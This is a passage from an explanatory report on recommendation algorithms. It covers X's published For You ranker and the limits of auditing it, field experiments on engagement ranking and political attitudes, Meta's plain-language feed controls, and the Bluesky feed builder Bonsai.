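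Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”* (2026) reproduces one of these reports. Two of the account's 383 posts in July (0.52%) had the spam label. According to the report, X had hidden them from recommendations to non-followers. The report didn't identify the two posts, so the author couldn't use it to check whether the detector had made a mistake. X generated the report on 8 August, and it covered nothing after July.

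An author's posts can rank low even if the report shows no labels. Posts rank lower if Phoenix predicts few replies to them, and Under the Hood doesn't show those predictions.

### The filter for Brazil's elections

The August code also includes Brazil2026ElectionFilter, which X wrote to comply with the law. Brazil's electoral court requires recommendation systems to leave out candidates' accounts. X switched the filter on on 16 August, the first day of the official campaign, according to The Brazilian Report (2026). It keeps posts from candidates' registered accounts out of For You for anyone who doesn't follow them. People can still find the posts on the candidates' profiles and through search.

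Sarah B. Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, called the filter "censorship". Renata Gil, a judge who directs the court's international affairs, told The Brazilian Report that the court wasn't asking X to remove any posts. It wanted the algorithm to stop recommending candidates to people who didn't follow them.

Because X had published the filter, both sides could argue about an actual rule, and X's engineers had quoted the relevant law in a comment above it. But the code couldn't show whether the filter worked. In late August the court gave X 24 hours to explain its handling of more than 1,500 candidate accounts. OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Demands X Explain Algorithmic Bias in Candidate Recommendations* (2026), an AI-generated summary, first describes the accounts as wrongly excluded but later describes the exclusion as incomplete. The second version of the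 complaint fits the court's rule better. Either way, the dispute was about which accounts the filter covered in practice, and checking that requires data from the live system.

### What outsiders can check

Bekavac and Mayer developed a method for auditing this kind of code and applied it to the older repository, about 615,000 lines, as it stood after the 2025 update. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, setting aside anything that the running system never calls. Then they sorted the components into four classes:

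- **Class I:** the auditor can see both the logic and its values, as with the formula that scales X's reputation score.
- **Class II:** the auditor can see the logic, but X sets the values elsewhere.
- **Class III:** the auditor can see a call to a service or model, but not how it works.
- **Class IV:** the auditor can see only a name, as with an internal table of "evergreen" content.

They found 13 dead ends, where the code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X hadn't published. The components that filter and rank posts fell into Classes III and IV. Another 36 references to settings looked like dead ends but belonged to code left over from 2023, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for part of the current system.

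Those counts don't apply to the 2026 code, but the classes are still useful. Publishing the scoring weights moved them from Class II to Class I, provided the live system uses the same values. The prompts for the Grox classifiers are still hidden, although the call that uses them is visible. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the August release, also lists the advertising auction, some rule files and the live index that Phoenix searches. Several severity cut-offs for violations appear only as the placeholder 9.99.

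| Question | What the August release allows |
|---|---|
| Does the formula favour replies over likes? | Anyone can read the weights |
| Would more predicted reports push a post down? | Anyone can calculate the effect |
| How does a ranker of this design behave? | Researchers can run the small model or train another on synthetic data |
| What did Phoenix predict for a real post and viewer? | No answer without the live parameters and the viewer's history |
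| Does the reply-spam classifier make more mistakes with some groups? | No answer without the prompt, the model and checked examples |
| Does X run the published code? | No answer without access to the live system |

The small model in the third row has only two transformer layers. X's documentation describes the live model as larger but, as Onyx Digital Intelligence points out, doesn't give its size. Researchers who study the small model might find a bias that the large one doesn't have, or miss one that it does. Synthetic data has a similar limit, because a model trained on it learns whatever patterns X's engineers put in it.

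In July Musk promised to publish all of X's code and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release covered only the For You system. A reviewer with access could take a sample of live requests, run the published code on the same inputs with the live parameters, and compare its scores with the live system's. Because Phoenix scores each post independently of the others, a mismatch would be fairly easy to trace.

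The reviewer would have to repeat the check regularly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted after the 2023 release that platforms often change their scoring weights, and that a published list goes out of date unless the company maintains it.

### Does publishing code make X accountable?

The case that this is real transparency is much stronger than it was in January. X is the only major social network that publishes parts of its recommendation code, and anyone can now look up rules that users of other platforms have to guess at. Comparing releases also shows how X's policy has changed. In 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to figures cited by Bekavac and Mayer. It now counts ten times as much. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that engineers will consider code changes from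 outsiders, though X still decides which to accept.

Engadget interviewed critics of the January release, and X has since met some of their objections. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, complained that outsiders had no model to run, and they now have a small one. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argued that decisions are moving into neural networks that even X's engineers have trouble understanding, which the later releases don't address. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever rules surround it.

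For example, suppose post B is in a language for which Phoenix has little data, and it predicts a 2% chance of a reply when the true chance is 4%. B's score falls from 0.103 to 0.003, even though the scoring weights are the same for every language. A reader could read the whole repository without finding the error, because it is in the learned parameters.

Some Slashdot readers doubted that the live system matches the published code and suspected that it boosts Musk's own posts. Finding no such rule in the repository wouldn't disprove the suspected boost, because X could be running different code, and a ranker trained on engagement can favour a famous account without an explicit rule. Outsiders can measure what the feed shows. A study summarised by Nature Asia (2026), for example, found that X's algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts. Such measurements don't identify which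 part of the system is responsible.

X could narrow the gap by publishing how often Phoenix predicted a reply or a report, and how often one followed, for each language and type of account. It could do this without releasing its live parameters or anyone's private history. These figures would have exposed the error in post B's score. They would not settle whether replies deserve ten times the weight of likes, but people can at least debate that using the August code.

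## Field studies of engagement ranking on X

X's code shows how the ranker adds up its predictions, but not how the resulting feed, For You, affects its readers. To study that, researchers compare For You with Following, which in 2023 showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Users can switch between the two feeds in the app, so researchers can run experiments without the company's help.

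### Seven weeks on an assigned feed

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one of X's two feeds in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 participants, about 85% of whom said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The main analysis includes those who didn't, so it slightly understates the effects.

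Before the experiment, 1,206 of these people used the chronological feed and 3,759 used the algorithmic one, X's default. The researchers measured the effect of switching the algorithm on in the first group and off in the second, each time comparing people who switched with people who stayed on their original feed. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Affective polarisation means liking one's own party and disliking the other.

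| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

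The first five effects of switching the algorithmic feed on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. On individual questions, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

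These estimates come from only the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, so they are less certain than estimates from the full sample would be. The 95% confidence interval for the combined attitudes is 0.04 to 0.21. Most of the change seems to have been among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test that reliably.

To see what the algorithm changed, the researchers had 784 participants run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, and 599 ran it again at the end. The researchers used Llama 3 to label the posts.

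| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative in content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal in content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The conservative tilt is much smaller than the fall in posts from news organisations. Conservative activists' share of posts rose from 8.4% to 11.0%, and liberal activists' share rose from 12.9% to 16.1%. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average, though this must be partly because a chronological feed shows posts before they have had time to collect likes.

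The experiment doesn't show whether the tilt came from ranking by engagement or from a deliberate choice by X. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, favours the first explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he describes the shift in attitudes as a possible by-product of a system that amplifies whatever attracts attention, in this case conservative content. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found a tilt towards right-wing content after Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, years before Musk bought the company. That makes the first explanation more plausible, but it doesn't rule out later changes by Musk. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 automated accounts during the 2024 presidential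 election and found that right-leaning accounts gained most from recommendations to people who didn't follow them.

### Why switching off did not undo the shift

Gauthier and colleagues explain this by a change in whom people followed. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists, while their following of liberal accounts didn't change significantly. The new follows also changed the chronological feed they would have seen on switching back. Its share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched, although this estimate comes from the small group that ran the extension at the end.

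Even a few new follows can change a chronological feed substantially, because accounts that post more take up more of it. Suppose someone follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, and the algorithm leads her to follow two activists who each post 25 times a day. If she then switches to the chronological feed, the activists supply 50 of its 150 daily posts, or a third.

Most people in the switching-off group had probably built their list of followed accounts while the algorithm was on, and they kept that list after switching it off. The published figures imply a fairly narrow 95% interval for this group, about −0.03 to +0.06 for all attitudes combined, which rules out a leftward shift as large as the rightward shift from switching on.

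However, the researchers inferred the persistence by comparing two different groups, not by switching the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits left the results much the same, but the groups may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much control people wanted over what they read.

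### The null results from Facebook and Instagram

Before this experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little political effect. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The switch didn't significantly change their polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months.

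Both findings can be true because Meta's experiment only switched the algorithm off, and switching it off had no detectable effect on attitudes on X either. Facebook users who left the algorithmic feed kept the friends and pages they had added while using it. The outcomes also differed. Switching the algorithm on at X changed attitudes about matters in the news that summer, but it didn't change party loyalty or affective polarisation.

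A second Meta experiment fits this explanation less well. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 people during the same election. This directly changed what people saw, whomever they followed, but had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes. Long-established attitudes may be hard to shift by removing some of the content that supports them, or Facebook may have had less political influence than X. Political and news sources supplied only a small fraction of what Facebook users saw, whereas nearly half the posts in the X study were political.

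A stronger test, which no one has yet run, would randomly assign new users to a feed before they had followed anyone, then switch some of them later. The current evidence supports a modest effect of X's algorithm on opinions about current events in 2023. It is still unclear whether starting to use Facebook's algorithm has a similar effect.

### Asking people which posts they want

An algorithm could make a feed angrier because users want angrier posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they surveyed 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's algorithmic feed, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets at random and asked several questions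 about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. People also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's choices. These effects are larger than those in the Nature experiment, but they are differences in the tweets themselves and in readers' immediate reactions, and the reactions may not last.

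Even so, people wanted the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and reading them made people a little happier as well as angrier. For political tweets, however, people preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement ranking therefore seems to be a weak but useful guide to what people want in general, but a misleading one for politics.

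Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly 20 tweets. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, and readers felt no better about the two sides.

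A small change to the way ties were broken avoided much of this problem. Many tweets had the same score, and the first version ordered them at random. Putting tweets without hostility first sharply reduced hostile content without increasing people's exposure to their own side. Both simulations used only about 20 tweets, roughly half of them chosen for engagement. With X's full stock of posts, a feed could perhaps include civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome.

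### Scoring posts for values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied whether users share the values that posts express, as distinct from whether they want to see those posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users rated the importance of 19 basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition and societal security. A language model, fine-tuned on people's judgments of posts, scored how strongly each post expressed each value. Its design allowed for people's frequent disagreement about which values a post expresses and how strongly.

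The researchers looked only at posts from accounts that each person followed, so the posts For You adds from other accounts don't affect their results. They estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of amplification. The ranker favoured posts about following rules, societal security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature.

They then measured how well the amplified values matched each person's own, using a rank correlation, where −1 means exactly opposite orders. Among the values just mentioned, the ranker's order was rule-following, security, tradition, caring. Someone who put caring first and ranked the other three as the ranker did would have a correlation of:

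1 − 6 × (3² + 1² + 1² + 1²) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = −0.2

Each number in the first bracket is how many places a value moved. A feed that neglects one important value but otherwise matches a person's priorities can therefore have a correlation of −0.2.

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. What the ranker amplified did not match their values, with an average correlation of −0.15. The next table shows the results by party and adds people's own engagement over the following 24 hours.

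| Correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that the ranker amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A second study found nearly the same figure for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The party difference is therefore better established than the claim that the feed is misaligned for everyone. In an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers say the misalignment is more than four times greater for Democrats, but that ratio means little because the Republican figure is close to zero and changed sign in the replication.

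The result also doesn't show that people disliked what they saw. Someone who cares about nature may want to read about a plan to cut down a forest, even in a post that celebrates economic growth. Epstein acknowledged in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that feeds matched to people's values could become echo chambers. This concern applies to tools that re-rank feeds by users' stated values, such as one by Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025).

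### Replies, and X's response

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause much of the mismatch. People tend to like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies were only 6.8% of the recorded engagement. But at the 2023 weight of 27 likes per reply, they would have contributed about two thirds of the total score if all other engagement had been likes (6.8 × 27 = 184 points for every 93 from likes). Arguing with a few infuriating posts could therefore lead the ranker to show a person more of them, which would prompt more angry replies.

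There is little direct evidence for this loop. The researchers had value scores for 961 acts of engagement by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the reply figures are based on about 65 replies, split between two parties. The researchers also had to assume that the 2023 weight, which Bekavac and Mayer trace to documentation in a separate repository, still applied in late 2024. The Stuff article calls the weight on replies "the smoking gun", but the paper says the mechanism still needs to be tested causally.

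The party difference is harder to explain. Epstein told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to reply to posts they disagree with. The study offers some support for the first idea, because the posts that drew the most engagement across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A ranker that learns from all users' engagement could therefore favour such posts even for Democrats who never reply to them.

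Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed in August 2026 that the ranking had once favoured replies in this way, but said it no longer did. He said predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger). In July, X multiplied the weight given to predicted replies by 15 for posts from friends, which he said reduced ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level. His statements support the account of how the older feed worked, since he had access to data that outsiders lack.

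The claimed improvement is harder to assess, because Bier gave no data or definition of ragebait. In X's August code, the boost for posts by people who follow the viewer back is only fourfold, so he may have been describing a different version. X has also kept changing the system. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's AI-assisted reading of the code from December, describes labels that can cancel the points for predicted replies on posts that fish for replies. Mick couldn't confirm that the live ranker applies this rule. Repeating the 2024 study on today's feed would show whether the changes worked.

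### People who clicked one thing and wanted another

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, observed the same gap in individuals. They showed Americans aged 18 to 24 a mock feed of eight Facebook posts, half of them from low-quality sources, and gave them a minute to react as they normally would. Each person then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with a kind of low-quality post but gave it one coin or none.

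They interviewed 20 people who showed this gap and asked them to design a feed for one of three fictional young people: a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a conservative. Participants chose and ordered posts from a set of 15. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top than a feed that ranked the same posts by popularity, and resembled that feed less than random selections did. The participants' feeds contained about as much political variety as the popularity feed. Several participants blamed the gap on algorithms that optimise for engagement, although the mock feed in which they had clicked the low-quality posts wasn't personalised.

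The political variety here differs from the simulated Twitter feed, which dropped tweets from the other side, but the two tasks were also very different. People may be more even-handed when they design a feed for a stranger than when they choose for themselves, especially with a researcher watching. The study excluded the four people who showed no gap, so it can't be used to estimate how common the gap is. It does show that some people can describe a better feed than their own clicks would produce, and give reasons for it.

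### Would better predictions widen the gap?

All the data on X in these studies come from 2023 and 2024, before X published the ranker it built from Grok's code. The studies used language models only to label posts. They are therefore evidence about feeds that rank by engagement, and they don't show whether using a language model makes such a feed better or worse.

Still, language models may help platforms predict engagement more accurately. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary of the values study, says that as an algorithm gets better at interpreting people's behaviour, it moves further from what they care about. Epstein and colleagues didn't test that claim, because they studied one ranker over two months and didn't compare it with a more accurate one.

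A simple model suggests that the answer depends on the kind of post. Suppose a feed shows the posts with the highest predicted engagement. If posts follow bell curves and the prediction errors have nothing to do with what people want, then:

average stated preference for the posts shown = s × a × c

Here s measures how selective the feed is; it is about 1.75 if the feed shows the top 10% of posts. The accuracy a is the correlation between predicted and actual engagement, and c is the correlation between engagement and stated preference. The values of c below are invented, but their signs match what Milli and colleagues found. Results are in standard deviations above or below the average post.

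| | Accuracy 0.4 | Accuracy 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in general, c = 0.1 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Political posts, c = −0.2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |

Doubling the accuracy doubles both the benefit where engagement and stated preference agree and the harm where they conflict. So a better predictor could improve someone's feed overall while making its political part worse. The model does not include creators, who may respond to a more accurate ranker by making more of whatever it ranks highly.

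*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment suggesting that accurate predictions of what people will enjoy can still leave them dissatisfied. The experiment compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they wished they wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A platform that measured only clicks and enjoyment would therefore have chosen the recommendations that left people less willing to return.

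Better predictions could also narrow the gap if the score includes the right outcomes. X already subtracts points for predicted mutes and "not interested" clicks, so predicting those more accurately should remove more unwanted posts. A model that reads text might also learn to distinguish a friendly reply from a furious one. That would help only if X gave the two different weights, since otherwise a predicted furious reply would raise a post's score as much as a friendly one.

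X could test this directly by randomly assigning users to a weaker or a stronger predictor, keeping the scoring weights the same, and asking both groups which posts they wanted to see. Outside researchers can survey users, but they can't change the predictor.

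## Meta: telling the feed in words what to show

The researchers who studied X had to survey people to learn which posts they wanted. In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, began letting people describe in ordinary language what they want to see in their feeds.

### From Dear Algo to Your Algorithm

Users of Threads, Meta's rival to X, used to post joking pleas that began "Dear algorithm", according to TechBriefly's *Threads users can now control their feed by posting to the algorithm* (2026). In February, Meta based a control called Dear Algo on these posts. A user writes a public post that starts with "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, such as podcasts. The request changes the user's feed for three days, and anyone who reposts it gets the same change, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Users can review and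 delete their requests in the settings.

Threads has to approve a request first. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that the feed should then update within minutes and the extra posts come with a note explaining why they appear. If the user engages with many of them, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing that kind of post after the three days.

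This way of producing a lasting change probably works better for requests to see more of a topic than for requests to see less. Someone who asks for more baseball sees baseball posts, and her clicks on them become training data for the ranker. Someone who asks for fewer posts about illness has fewer chances to ignore or dismiss them, so the log contains little new evidence about her tastes. Unless Meta also trains the ranker on the request itself, the old estimate of her interest is unlikely to change much, and the posts may return on the fourth day.

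Threads added Your Algo on 16 June. Requests are private, so people don't have to reveal a health worry publicly to change their feed. They can set a request to last one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026).

Facebook's version, Your Algorithm, followed on 13 October. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that users can add or remove topics that the system has inferred, or describe what they want to a chatbot. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. The controls cover both the main feed and Reels, Meta's short videos. In a statement quoted by Sunil (2026) in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, Meta says that language models interpret the requests and that recommendations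 adapt within the same session. Meta set an expiry date for requests on Threads but doesn't appear to have done so on Facebook.

In an essay reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explains what language models add. Instagram's ranking systems already represented posts as embeddings, which people couldn't read. A language model can name a cluster of similar posts, for example "men's fashion". Users can then see which clusters the system associates with them and ask for changes by name. If Facebook's tool works the same way, the ranker doesn't need to understand English, so Meta avoids the loss of language ability that YouTube's engineers ran into. But the ranker can act only on the parts of a request that the software can translate into something the ranker uses. In June, Mosseri said Instagram was still working on requests about people,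 moods and types of content.

| Control | How the user makes a request | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dear Algo (Threads) | A public post in ordinary words | Lasts three days |
| Your Algo (Threads) | A private request for more or less of a topic | Lasts one, three or seven days |
| Your Algorithm (Facebook) | Free text, a list of topics, answers to follow-up questions | Changes recommendations in the same session |
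| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | A list of inferred topics to add to or cut | Covers the feed, Reels and Explore |
| Manage Topics (TikTok) | Sliders for topics, plus keyword filters that also catch related words | Sliders make a topic rarer or more common without eliminating it |
| Snooze Topics (X) | A choice of topics | Hides them for 24 hours |

The table omits X's promised promptable feed because X doesn't appear to have launched it as of early December 2026. In June Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, posted a video of a prototype in which Grok turns a written request into sliders for topics such as AI and sports, according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). Bier said X had tried many such designs but still doubted that toggles could express what people want from a feed, or that X could turn those settings into the right posts. X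 does offer Custom Timelines, a paid feature described in Biswas's *This new X feature lets Grok AI control your feed*. The user picks a topic and Grok builds a separate timeline around it, leaving For You unchanged.

### A request that conflicts with behaviour

*You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. Suppose this person asks for no more illness videos, then a week later watches one to the end. The log records only that they finished it, not whether they enjoyed it, were frightened by it, or wanted to check whether it was true.

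The result depends on how engineers built the control. In this invented example, the score is the predicted chance that she will finish a video, and a cooking video scores 0.40 throughout. The table shows the score of a new illness video.

| Design | Before she watches one | After she watches one to the end |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Filter | Removed | Removed |
| Added term of −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
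| One more input to the model | 0.25 | 0.55 |

A filter applies her request regardless of what she watches, but its accuracy depends on the software that decides which videos are about illness. If 20 of 100 candidate videos are about illness, and the software misses two of them and wrongly flags four of the other 80, she still gets two illness videos and loses four she never objected to.

An added term lowers the score by a fixed amount. Here the penalty works until she finishes one illness video, after which the next one ranks above the cooking video. A penalty of more than 0.35 would have kept it below, so the strength of her request depends on a number that an engineer picked and that she can't see.

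In the third design, the model uses both her request and her history. Suppose that 55% of people who make such a request and later finish an illness video also finish the next one they see. A model trained to predict viewing will correctly give the new video 0.55 and rank it first, even if it has interpreted her request perfectly. A more capable language model would not solve this, because the error is in what training rewards. Engineers would have to penalize the model during training for violating a request, even when the person watches the video.

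Meta's staff decide which design applies, and Meta uses more than one. Meta's *User Control* describes Hidden Words as a filter that hides suggested posts if their captions or hashtags contain words the user has listed. "Show less" acts like a term added to the ranking score. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* says it temporarily lowers the score of a post and others like it. Trattner reports that Meta says it combines Facebook's new written requests with existing signals. That fits either the second or the third design, which can behave differently. Meta's announcement of Dear Algo doesn't explain how Threads weighs a request against behaviour either.

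Trattner wants an explicit pause or removal to hold for its stated period unless the user changes it, while a softer "show less" could still adapt to behaviour. This seems sensible, since "less" leaves room for judgment in a way that "none until June" doesn't. The request also needs a clear scope, because a person who wants fewer disaster videos may still want to see her local newspaper's posts and to find its disaster coverage by searching.

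The strict version has drawbacks, too. She might get a diagnosis of her own and forget that she had switched the topic off. Bier raised a harder case, in which a user has opted out of news and then an earthquake or a terrorist attack happens. X hadn't decided whether to override the user's choice. A platform could make an exception for emergencies without letting ordinary viewing cancel a request, but it would have to tell people about the exception when they make the request.

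### Reviews are not instructions

LinkedIn's results suggest that text about a person helps most when a recommender has little behaviour to learn from. But a recommender that predicts well from text won't necessarily follow instructions, even if the text is something people wrote themselves, such as product reviews. People review things they have already used, and their reviews explain tastes that their past choices already reflect, so a model that predicts more of the same will often be right. An instruction is usually only a sentence or two, and people often write one because they want the feed to stop following their past behaviour. The woman in Trattner's example might have written a glowing review of a documentary about the illness during those two weeks. A recommender that relied on the review would suggest another documentary like it, against her later instruction. People who write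 reviews may also be unusually good at describing what they like, so a model that works well with reviews may not work as well with other people's requests.

Critiques, meaning comments on what a recommender has just suggested, are closer to instructions. Google Research's *REGEN* reports that adding them to the input improved recommendations of office products from Amazon. The desired item appeared among a hybrid model's top ten suggestions 14.0% of the time, up from 12.4%. But a critique such as "the same pen, but in red" narrows the search for one particular product, whereas "less stressful news" has no single right answer, and a recommender has to keep following it for days while taking in the person's new behaviour. Kuaishou's public benchmark includes written requests as well, but it also counts an answer as right if the person engaged with the item afterwards.

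A better offline test would keep a person's history the same and change only the written instruction. If "more illness videos" and "no illness videos" produce nearly the same list, the model isn't following the instruction, even if it predicts clicks well.

### Testing the controls from outside

Outsiders could run a similar test on the live controls. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic comes back early, whether "show less" makes a topic rarer than it would have been without the request, and whether people understand what replaces it. The second check needs a comparison group. If illness videos fall from 8% to 3% of someone's feed after a request, but also fall from 8% to 5% for similar people who made no request, because the news has moved on, the request accounts for only two of the five percentage points.

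To study the conflict between words and behaviour, researchers could recruit people who see a lot of illness videos and randomly assign them to four groups. Half would make the request, and half of each set would then watch one illness video to the end. These invented results show the number of illness videos per 100 recommendations over the following week:

| | No request | Request |
|---|---|---|
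| No illness video watched | 6 | 2 |
| One watched to the end | 9 | 5 |

The request still has an effect after the viewing, since 5 is less than 9, but a single video has more than doubled the requesters' figure. If the 5 were a 9, one video would have cancelled the request's effect. With a strict filter, both figures in the right-hand column would stay near zero, apart from classification errors. Researchers could therefore learn much about how a control behaves without seeing Meta's code, although in a small study they might not be able to distinguish a filter with a poor classifier from a weak added term.

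They would need to repeat the test with different topics and wordings, on both the main feed and Reels. They should also count wanted posts that disappear by mistake, and keep testing after a request expires to see whether a suppressed topic returns. A survey could show whether people prefer the new feed. As Trattner points out, a control that passed all these tests could still have no effect on polarisation or mental health.

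Meta's Dear Algo announcement gives no figures for how much a request changes a feed. In November 2026, Trattner, who researches news recommenders, still called tests of corrections over time "the next step", which suggests that few, if any, independent ones exist.

### The choice users don't get

Mosseri argues for these tools on the grounds that following an account no longer shapes a feed as effectively as it once did. Platforms filled their feeds with posts from strangers, and people had no other way to tell the system what they wanted. He thinks this explains some of the unease people feel about social media, and that giving them more control is also in Instagram's business interest. Typing a sentence is easier than finding the right menu, and a list of inferred topics lets people correct a wrong guess that they might otherwise never have known about.

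The main objection is that users can change the feed's topics but not what its ranking model optimizes for. The Next Web (2026) describes Instagram's tool as a visible lever that leaves the recommendation model that drives engagement in place. Suppose a user asks for more baseball, and the model predicts that she will spend 20 seconds on a game report and 45 on a furious argument about an umpire. Both posts fit her request, but if viewing time decides the order, the argument comes first.

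She could ask for no arguments, once the software can handle requests about mood. That would help, but she would have to notice and name each thing she disliked about engagement ranking. Meta also offers feeds of posts from followed accounts, newest first, so users can leave engagement ranking. But they can't keep the recommendations and have Meta rank them by, say, whether people were later glad to have read them. They would need a feed built outside the platform for that, if Meta allowed one.

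The controls can also become part of the ranking objective. In June 2026, before the new Facebook tool, Meta's list of the predictions behind Facebook's suggested posts included how long someone would look at a post, whether they would share it, and whether they would press "Show more" if Facebook offered the button. Someone who presses it is deliberately stating a preference, which is probably a better signal than a pause in scrolling, but Meta still decides how much the prediction counts.

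People who never open the settings get none of these benefits, and Cunningham and colleagues found that few users touched the older controls. Typed requests may attract more users, and if they do, Meta's incentives will matter. Improvements to its recommenders raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. If written requests made people happier with their feeds but led them to spend ten minutes less a day in the app, the new controls would be a failure as measured by time spent.

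## Tools outside the platform that build or re-rank feeds

Outside developers don't necessarily share a platform's interest in keeping people in its app. They can use a language model to build a new feed for a user or researcher, or to re-rank the one the platform sends.

### Bonsai: a feed from a written description

El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe a tool for Bluesky, a social network whose open protocol lets outsiders supply feeds that appear in the ordinary app. The user describes a feed in a few sentences, and Bonsai builds it in four steps:

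1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turns the description into a list of sources (accounts, hashtags, existing feeds) and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit both.
2. The software collects up to 100 posts per source from the past 96 hours, then checks for new ones every half hour.
3. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's wishes. A post that fits a strong preference gets at least 8, one the user wants less of gets 1 or 2, and the software drops anything with a 0.
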